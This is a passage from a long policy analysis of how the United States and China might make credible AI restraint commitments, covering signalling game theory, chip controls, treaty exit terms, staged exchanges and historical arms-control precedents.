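Patell and Guest give the most detailed account of how the United States could make a promise of restraint credible. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even with AI that would make this easy. The promise is narrow, since the United States could still use AI to grow richer than its rivals and overtake them in science. Some Americans would call even this an undue concession. Patell and Guest reply that a preventive war with a near-equal would hurt the United States badly even if it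 won, and that it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

### Why a sincere promise may not convince

An assurance that the leading state gives today has to bind it later, when it is much more powerful. Rivals know how the United States behaves while other nuclear powers can hurt it, but they can infer little from that about how it would behave if those powers no longer could. A penalty that looks large today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. This is an extreme case of the shift in power that breaks deals in Powell's model.

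The people who gave the assurance may also leave office or change their minds. Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen covered only the time when the two of them were in charge. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst about future leaders, because no official has ever held this much power, so none has a record of using it well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could itself help a dictator take power at home, bringing about the change of leadership that rivals feared.

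Both problems affected the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could shield itself from retaliation. President George W. Bush legally withdrew from it in 2002. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States was much stronger than Russia, and none of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty were still in charge.

### Four kinds of costly signal

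A state can back its words with a costly signal, but only some kinds of cost work. The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper use a small game to show why. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. State B can still stop it by starting a preventive conflict, in which each state would lose c. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from this, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both score zero. Only A knows whether it is aggressive or restrained.

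Suppose c is 20 and V_B and V_D are both 100. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to be aggressive, because it then expects to lose more than 20 by waiting.

| Kind of signal | When A pays | Example | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Works if the penalty is at least 100 |
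| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI follow rules | Fails |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a programme of such research | Fails |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | Works if the deposit is at least 100 |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding the conflict. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to prevent a conflict in which it would lose 20. An aggressive state would pay up to 120, because peace saves it 20 now and lets it take 100 later. So B learns nothing from seeing A pay, since an aggressive state would match any sum a restrained one would offer. Spreading the payments over later years doesn't change this.

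Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change A's incentives once it is strong. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 60, an aggressive A still gains 40 by breaking it. If the penalty is at least 100 (in general, at least V_D), even an aggressive A has no reason to break the promise. B can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell whether A is aggressive.

In one special case, the signal also exposes an aggressive state. Such a state might fear that B could catch up if it left its advantage unused, and might consider that worse than a conflict today. It would then rather fight at once than accept a penalty of 120 or more (V_D + c), so its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

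A penalty that large is hard to find. Breaking a pledge damages a state's reputation, and in an experiment by Cebul and colleagues, a record of keeping promises made China's assurance more believable. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments punish a state by refusing to deal with it later, which matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by breaking its promise, because its government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt that this would be enough.

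A deposit avoids some of these difficulties because the state can lose it even if nobody is angry. The deposit still has to be worth as much to the state as domination would be.

The appendices treat a change of leaders separately. If a restrained A turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, B expects to lose p × V_B by waiting. B therefore holds back only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 20% in the example. Patell and Guest present this as a way that even a tied-hands promise could fail. On the game's own payoffs, however, a penalty of 100 would stop new aggressive leaders as it would the old ones. A change of leaders matters if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders want domination more than anyone had allowed for. Since nobody has yet identified a penalty that is certain to be large enough, a rival would have good reason to worry about who takes power next.

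### Rules for models and chips

A state could also try to make the harmful act impossible, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build AI systems that lack the skills to design a disarming weapon, or that refuse to design one. The rival would then not have to guess anyone's intentions, but only if it could confirm that the guarantee was real.

One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document in which a developer sets out how the model should behave. The United States has already committed to such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A rival could read the specification and test any model sold to the public, but would learn little about the models that American armed forces use in secret. Training does not always make a model follow its specification, and someone with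 the model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

Patell and Guest would add three rules for government users. Only a few people could use a version without the sovereignty principles, removing those principles would trigger an audit, and officials could change the specification only through a public process. A government that meant to cheat would then have to involve more people and leave more evidence. These rules would make cheating harder, but the added deterrent would be far smaller than V_D.

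Even a model that reliably refused to plan an attack might help scientists invent a weapon that needs no AI, or help engineers build a successor that refuses nothing. In principle, developers could train each model to work only on successors that keep the same principles. But they would struggle to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong, and others could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

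Rules built into chips would bind future leaders more firmly than a specification, which a new president could cancel by order. Changing the rules in Aarne and Petrie's devices would require the other parties' consent. The government could still start producing chips without the devices, but that would take time, giving its rivals a chance to react.

A rival could use such chips to check that a known data centre was not training a model above an agreed size. They would be much less useful for ruling out a new weapon, because harm often depends on what people do with a result rather than on the calculation that produced it. The technology may also need several years of development, and a rival would still have to look for chips outside the scheme.

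### Putting Congress in the way

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without seeking its approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress agrees to let them continue. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued in 2018 that striking Syria was not war in the constitutional sense.

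Patell and Guest suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent the victim from hitting back. The wording would matter a lot. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a one-day strike by autonomous weapons could fall outside it on both counts. That bill failed, as did two later ones with similar aims.

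A first strike might also be covert. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members, or tell Congress afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning the two branches dispute. Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline. It could also end the waivers that let the Pentagon disclose its most secret weapons programmes to only a handful of legislators, at least for weapons developed with AI.

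Such laws would show a rival that a president could not lawfully act alone, and public debate would give it some warning, but Congress could still approve. A president who expected to win within hours might also act without approval and ask forgiveness later. New rules for AI weapons could backfire too, because rivals might take them as evidence that the United States had such weapons or soon would.

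China could not offer much of this if it were the state ahead. Its legislature does not overrule the party leadership, so a law requiring the legislature's consent to a first strike would not reassure American leaders.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

The paper's remaining measures would bind the United States more tightly. Patell and Guest call these measures speculative, think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and are not sure that it should.

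In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. But if the owner gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. The paper proposes depositing something the owner can use without ever getting it back. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

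The size of the deposit is also a difficulty. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a million of them would be worth roughly $31 billion, or about a thousandth of what the American economy produces in a year. That is very little compared with what a state could gain by dominating the world. Losing the chips would matter more if they made up a large share of American computing power and the armed forces needed them for the attack. To keep pace with AI-driven growth, the deposit could rise over time or include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

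An aggressive United States might also take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so American forces would have to attack the rival and the host at the same time. But a small country might hesitate to anger a far more powerful one before it was sure an attack was under way. Keeping chips abroad would also expose the models running on them to theft, which is already one of Washington's main worries.

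The United States could promise restraint by building active shields, which are weapons that can fire only after someone else has attacked. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher, described such weapons in 1987. Nuclear powers already fit their warheads with locks that stop a rogue officer from firing them, but no country has built a lock that restrains its own government. The promise would be credible only if shields made up most of the arsenal and the rival were sure that the United States was not building ordinary weapons alongside them.

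The weapon must also recognise an attack correctly, even though its owner would want the ability to fake one and an enemy would want to hide a real one. Simpler limits are harder to fool. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that switches itself off when it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile could not be used to start a war against that rival or to retaliate, so the United States would be unlikely to put this limit on weapons it relies on for deterrence. It might suit drones or defensive missiles better.

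The United States could also arrange to lose assets automatically if there were evidence that it had launched a first strike. For example, the power to important military data centres could be cut. The paper compares this with the snapback clause in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. A false alarm would be far more dangerous here than in a dispute over sanctions, because an enemy could forge the evidence to disarm the United States just before attacking it. Letting American officials override the mechanism could reduce this risk, but they could then override it during a real first strike too.

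Chips held abroad seem the most useful of these measures for a settlement. A rival could count them, the United States could go on using them, and the two sides could start with a small number and add more. The chips would have to be part of a larger package, as the paper recommends for all its measures, because no likely deposit comes close to V_D.

### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance is very hard. If a rival is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that it wants to use it, only a combination of heavy political commitments and technical breakthroughs might persuade the rival to wait. If the rival doubts either point, a promise only has to reduce its fear enough that it doesn't attack.

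The game can show how much a promise of restraint helps. B compares what it would lose in a conflict with what it expects to lose by waiting. The expected loss from waiting now depends on both the chance that A gains the advantage and the chance that A would then use it. The table keeps V_B at 100.

| Chance that A gains the advantage | Highest chance of A using it that B would tolerate, if conflict costs 20 | The same, if conflict costs 50 |
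|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | Any |
| 25% | 80% | Any |
| 20% or less | Any | Any |

Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A would use an advantage if it gained one. If B is sure that A will gain one, A's assurances have to cut that figure to 20%. If B thinks A has a 50% chance of gaining one, they only have to cut it to 40%, which a package of modest measures might achieve.

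If B expected the advantage to be temporary, the promise would only have to last until B caught up. The game also understates B's caution, because it assumes a preventive attack always succeeds. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme.

But a leader who fears for the country's survival may not weigh risks this way. The probabilities in the table are also guesses, and a single alarming intelligence report could change them.

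### The case against trusting anyone with superintelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that assurances would fail because states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. An American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes, they write, would not reassure Russia. They expect a powerful state to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to its own existence.

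They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage described earlier as MAIM. In this essay they tie this threat to AI research that runs without human researchers, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They argue that the threat would give governments a reason to accept inspections, which they don't expect governments to hurry into otherwise.

The Russian example shows that a bare promise would fail. Patell and Guest agree, classing private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk". They object that the opposing view leaves out the possibility of building trust deliberately, with deposits, laws and technical limits. Hendrycks and Khoja do not examine these measures, though their own plan also depends on a promise, discussed earlier, that inspected sites will be left alone.

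The sceptics' case gets stronger with time, though. Several of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* need technology that is years away, and the doubts that make a partial promise sufficient may fade as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues already see what may be the early stages of a cycle in which AI speeds up its own development. They think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading systems were clearly in such a cycle. An assurance made at that point would probably come too late, whatever backed it.

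Chinese leaders do not seem to be close to such a conclusion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay by the RAND researcher Mazarr, finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from Guest's institute, IAPS, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical of large language models than their American counterparts. But it expects China to watch American laboratories closely and to understand what it sees. The United States may therefore have a chance to build up its assurances while its main rival is still fairly calm.

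### Keeping rivals level, or leaving the systems unbuilt

All the measures so far assume that one state gains a large lead and chooses not to abuse it. States could instead agree that no state gets far ahead. Aarne and Petrie list several ways to preserve such a balance besides caps on computing power. The leader could share access to its best models, perhaps for a price, by sending them to secured chips in other countries. The recipients could use the models in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Each bloc could also hold keys to the other's computing, like those described earlier. The weaker bloc could then threaten to shut down the leader's systems unless it slowed down or shared its technology.

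A state that is behind should prefer a balance to a promise of restraint. The promise might rule out weapons people can already imagine, such as a near-perfect missile defence. But if the leading state later discovered something nobody had foreseen, the weaker state would have to bargain again with much less to bargain with. The leading state prefers restraint because it can keep its lead. In a negotiation between Washington and Beijing, this difference could be harder to settle than the details of any escrow.

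Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, that Washington keep up in AI and show restraint in using it, and that American society become more resilient to attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so no single moment would give one side total control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

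Resilience in the weaker state would help a promise of restraint. A country that could survive the worst its rival might do has a smaller V_B, and so less reason to attack first. Resilience is more of a problem when the leader pursues it. Mazarr proposes that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, which would make the country safer from sabotage but its data centres much harder to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such hardening as a drastic escalation.

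A promise of restraint also depends on the state keeping control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes control less likely, because it leaves less time and money for safety research and discourages the two governments from working together on safety. If the United States lost control of a superintelligent system, its laws, deposits and good intentions would not protect China or its own citizens.

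Leaving such systems unbuilt would address both dangers, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires this. A ban would make the leader give up its lead, a far greater sacrifice than making a promise. It would also become harder to sustain as algorithms improved. A government that accepted the ban would want proof that its rivals had stopped too, and would be very unlikely to agree to stop first.

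## What is exchanged, in what order, and how parties may leave

A government that caps its AI programme or opens its sites will want something in return and will want to know how easily the other side could withdraw it.

| What the state receives | How the giver could take it back |
|---|---|
| AI chips shipped to its territory | It can stop new deliveries, but delivered chips keep working for years |
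| Rented computing power in another country | Within hours, by closing the account |
| Use of a rival's AI models over the internet | Within hours |
| A copy of a model's weights | It can't |
| Relief from tariffs or sanctions | Within days, by decree |
| A share of the medicines, tools or income from joint projects | It can withhold future shares |
| A promise not to attack or sabotage | By breaking it, without warning |

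The giver would rather provide rented computing power than the chips the receiver would prefer. Access to models has the same problem. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) points out that Washington can use export orders as a "kill switch" on American models, which gives other countries a reason not to depend on them. MacCarthy suggests that a neutral body set safety standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and that models that meet them be sold in both countries. American companies would gain too, since many of them already use Chinese models.

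### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

The Trump administration has loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Officials presented the reversal as a bargaining chip. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also describes it as a tacit admission that Chinese pressure, including over raw materials, had worked. That August, Trump signed an order extending the tariff truce with China. Risk analysts at RANE (2025) thought it probably covered chip exports as well.

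In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States, an American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. By May, the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

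Few of the H200s arrived at first. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

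That month Washington also closed a loophole by requiring suppliers to get a licence if a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the AI talks, is therefore in a good position to trade the rule for concessions in the talks if Trump wants to.

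Whether he should is disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of leverage", which uses AI exports to win concessions, and counted promoters of international safety standards among its supporters. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and weak enforcement make the controls a poor long-term chokepoint. If so, the supporters' case is stronger, because the controls will win fewer concessions each year and Washington should trade them away while they still have value.

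Opponents reply that the controls work too well to give up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that Chinese companies and leaders call the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI, and says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that McGuire suspects China of treating the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap. The experts it surveys disagree about whether a safety dialogue needs tighter or looser controls.

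The record so far supports the opponents on one point, since Washington has traded chips for calm over tariffs and minerals but has never publicly obtained a limit on AI development in return. Beijing has also shown little interest in H200s. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The newer Blackwell chips would presumably win larger concessions, but Trump has suggested selling them only in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA.

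Shipping chips is also a bigger step than it looks, because the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could do 10²⁶ operations in about two days if they were linked together.

### A supply that no rival can cut off

Countries that buy nuclear fuel abroad have long had a similar worry, that a supplier might cut them off over an unrelated dispute. This gives them a reason to build their own enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

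In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a reserve of reactor fuel, on condition that governments added $100 million. The reserve has been in a metals plant at Oskemen in Kazakhstan since 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor.

A state can buy from the IAEA's fuel reserve at market prices if its usual supply fails for political reasons and it cannot find another. It must also have full IAEA safeguards in force, and the agency's latest report must show no diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA's director-general applies these criteria, so supplier governments do not vote on individual sales. Buyers do not have to give up enrichment, which some developing countries had feared would be required. Kazakhstan, which hosts the reserve, has no sea route to most customers,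 so the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China. There is no public record of any state drawing on the reserve, which may mean that it reassures people or that it is too small to matter.

An AI institution could keep a reserve of computing power for members in good standing. The reserve would cost more than the uranium did, since 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price. Unlike uranium, the chips would also be out of date in a few years. The institution could avoid some of this waste by renting them out, while giving priority to any member that lost its supply.

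Under the November rule, Washington claims the right to control how American chips are used abroad, so storing them in Kazakhstan or Switzerland would not exempt them. The United States would have to waive that right in advance for chips in the reserve, and China might have to supply some of them.

### Why neither side wants to go first

Suppose two states agree to ten rounds of exchange. In each round, first one and then the other makes a concession that loses it 6 units of value and gains its partner 10. Over the whole exchange, each side gains 100 and gives up 60. A side that made all its concessions at the start could lose 60 if its partner cheated, but over ten rounds it can lose only 6 before it notices and stops.

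Small steps also give the other side a reason to be honest. If it withholds its concession in any round, it saves 6 but loses a net gain of 4 in every round that would have followed. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off whenever two or more rounds would have followed.

Near the end, this protection disappears. In the ninth round, only one more round remains, worth 4, so a party gains more by cheating. A partner who foresees this will not start the ninth round. The eighth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning can undo each earlier round in turn. The exchange is safer if nobody knows which round will be the last. If the chance of another round is w, the expected gain from future rounds is 4w/(1 − w), and cheating is no longer worthwhile once w reaches 60%. Benefits that continue indefinitely, such as a yearly chip quota, therefore sustain a deal better than a single final payment.

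One very large step can still ruin the exchange. Suppose the second state must give up an asset worth 50 to it. Even with a 90% chance of another round each time, the future rounds are worth only 36 to it, so it will take the last benefit and keep the asset. Negotiators can divide some large steps, for example by lowering a chip ceiling in stages, but a secret can only be revealed all at once.

A step can also give the state that receives it a decisive strategic advantage before the exchange is complete. That state no longer needs the remaining rounds, so the fear of losing them cannot restrain it. Small steps help against ordinary greed and distrust, but do much less against the sudden shifts in power in Powell's model.

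In their minerals truce, China and the United States are exchanging concessions in small steps. On November 24, China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until January 27. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that the extension brings the suspension into line with other parts of the truce, which expire on January 10. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military. Since China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, it gives up very little by extending the suspension two months at a time.

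The truce has held despite some provocation. China's Commerce Ministry said the November chip rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and the day after the minerals extension Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. Beijing has so far held back to see how strictly the United States enforces the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). But promises that last two months are a poor basis for decisions that take years to pay off, such as leaving a data centre unbuilt.

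### The staged path in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues sketch six hypothetical stages that could lead to their proposed ban on superintelligence. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The two countries would also begin research on verification. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before very large training runs.

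Stage three would be for negotiating the limits and testing ways to check how chips are used. The treaty would take effect in stage four, limiting training and consolidating chips. In stage five, governments would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, from controlling it to preventing mass unemployment. If they solved those problems, they would build superintelligence in stage six.

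By December 2026 the two governments had reached parts of the first two stages, with their oral understanding on military AI and their plan for an incident channel. Nearly everything in those stages requires little of either country and can be reversed. In stage four, each country would stop its leading laboratories and put its chips under inspection at about the same time, which is the kind of large step that the arithmetic shows to be risky. The sketch has no timetable and does not pair each concession with a benefit. A more cautious version might begin with a high ceiling and lower it every few months, with each reduction matched by a batch of chip licences. That would take longer, and the drafters' main fear is that there isn't much time.

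### When the limits should loosen

A state will hesitate to accept limits if it cannot see how they end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties and found that none listed conditions under which the whole agreement would end. They mostly dealt with a single state that wanted to leave.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
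| NPT (1968) | 25 years, later unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody left, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation without leaving |
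| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

Finke assumes an agreement among NATO members and China that caps training compute and then raises the cap in steps. A good condition for raising the cap would reflect the real level of danger, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have worked before. Finke ranks the criteria in that order, and no condition does well on all four.

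If the limits end on a fixed date, the condition is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check. However, the weak systems allowed under the limits might behave well and reveal little about stronger ones, and anyone who wanted the limits to stay could stage an accident. Progress in safety research is the condition most closely tied to the danger, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. If the limits ended only once a joint global AI project was formed, any state whose membership it required could keep them in force by refusing to join.

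Finke therefore recommends that the limits last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The members must approve them, and if they can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI moves so much faster.

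The weak point of Finke's proposal is that the limits apparently lapse after year five if the members can't agree even on an extension, so a government that wants to race only has to refuse to agree. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date, which can be changed only if both the United States and China consent. A country that benefits from those limits could keep them in place long after the danger had passed. The country that is ahead will probably prefer limits that lapse by default, and the one that is behind may prefer limits that continue.

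### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements that one study compared. The notice is short so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a country that never signed, if that country acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a site. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the agreement when the site opened.

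This works only if the member notices at once. If its intelligence agencies took a month to recognise the site, the member would still be bound for a month after the outsider started training. With 100,000 H100s, the outsider could complete two runs of 10²⁶ operations in that month. Four months' notice leaves plenty of time to respond to a gigawatt-scale site, which would take at least a year to build. It leaves very little if the limit is as low as 10²⁴ operations, because a builder might fit 10,000 H100s into an existing building in weeks and finish a run of that size in about 28 hours.

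The notice period looks worse when the state that leaves is a leading member. It already has data centres, so it can start a forbidden run on the day its notice expires, without waiting for construction. Suppose the United States gave notice on January 1 and China gave its own two weeks later. China would remain bound for two weeks after the United States was free, which is long enough for one run at the same 100,000-chip site. Negotiators could prevent this by copying the Washington Naval Treaty, which, once one country gave notice, would expire for every member on the same day.

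Scher and colleagues require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to either destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or remove them from its territory. The state remains open to attack if it works on superintelligence afterwards. They also mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

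Under these terms, a state would lose a great deal by leaving, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would be more likely to expel the inspectors and keep its chips than to ship them abroad first. Harsh exit terms also discourage states from joining. Finke's version requires less, and states are more likely to comply with it, though Finke would remove the right to withdraw entirely if no outsider could build frontier AI.

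### What binds the next government

The United States can make a promise in several legal forms, and a later government can escape from each in a different way.

| Form | How the United States makes it | How a later government can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate approve it | The president gives notice, as Bush did over missile defence |
| Act of Congress | Both chambers pass it and the president signs | Congress passes another act |
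| Executive agreement | The president concludes it | The next president withdraws |
| Agency rule | Officials publish it | Officials publish another |
| Political statement | Leaders announce it | Leaders stop acting on it |

The chip concessions of 2026 rest on a January agency rule that took effect on the day it was published, without prior public comment. Officials could reverse it just as quickly. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is even weaker because it consists of oral remarks.

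A treaty may not keep the United States in an agreement, because presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from treaties on their own. Congress can pass a law to prevent this. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested the ban. An AI treaty backed by a similar law would be the strongest written commitment the United States could make.

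It would also be the hardest to obtain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver on promises. But sixty-seven Senate votes usually require support from both parties, so winning them would give Beijing reason to think that the next president, of either party, might keep the deal.

China's leadership can easily ratify a treaty or ignore one, because no court or legislature will stop it. But Xi has no term limit, so his personal commitments may last longer than an American president's.

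### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine gave them up under two 1994 agreements, and the difference between the agreements shows the uses and limits of small steps.

In January, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that, within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would in return send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power stations. Each side could see whether the other was delivering. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

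In the Budapest Memorandum, signed that December by Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain, the three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight, like the one owed to NATO allies.

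Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. President Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but the memorandum did not oblige them to, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

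A guarantee is an assurance that also obliges the guarantor to act if another party breaks it. Even guarantees have gaps, since NATO's treaty, for example, lets each ally decide what help is necessary. But allied troops and joint planning, which Ukraine lacked, make a refusal to help much more awkward.

Ukraine's case is an imperfect test of what a state loses by disarming, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to take control of the weapons. Still, Ukraine had completed its part of the bargain by 1996, while the promises it received had to last indefinitely. A state that dismantled its AI programme in return for a promise of safety would be in the same position, so it would have reason to ask for continuing benefits or for a deposit of the kind Patell and Guest propose.

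### Penalties for a breach

The simplest penalty is to withhold benefits. If a state receives chips in monthly batches, its partners can hold back the next one without needing a court ruling or a vote. This suits small violations, since partners can resume deliveries once the state has corrected the fault.

Snapback applies the same idea to sanctions. Lifted penalties return unless the members vote to keep them lifted, so an ally of the accused state cannot protect it with a veto. But snapback cannot recover what the state has already received, such as chips or know-how. And the easier it is to trigger, the less the relief is worth, because companies will not sign long contracts in a country that could be back under sanctions within a month.

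The draft treaty sets out more steps for responding to a breach. A state accused of one must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours. If its explanation doesn't satisfy the other parties, the treaty's Executive Council can order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The treaty permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and the council reviews its conduct afterwards.

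These articles might work against a small country, but either the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. That leaves the last resort, Protective Actions, which any member may take without asking the council first. The draft forbids the other members to treat a justified strike as provocation or to retaliate. It is hard to imagine either nuclear power obeying that article after missiles hit its largest data centre.

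A snapback on chip deliveries would be more useful between these two, because either could use it without risking war. But it would need to come early, while the accused state still had more to gain from future deliveries than from the training run it was about to start.

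## What the Iran nuclear case shows

Governments have tried nearly all of these compromises with Iran: closer inspection, a modified programme, staged sanctions relief, snapback and a pledge not to attack. The standoff began in 2002, when an exile group exposed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and it remained unresolved in December 2026.

### The 2015 deal

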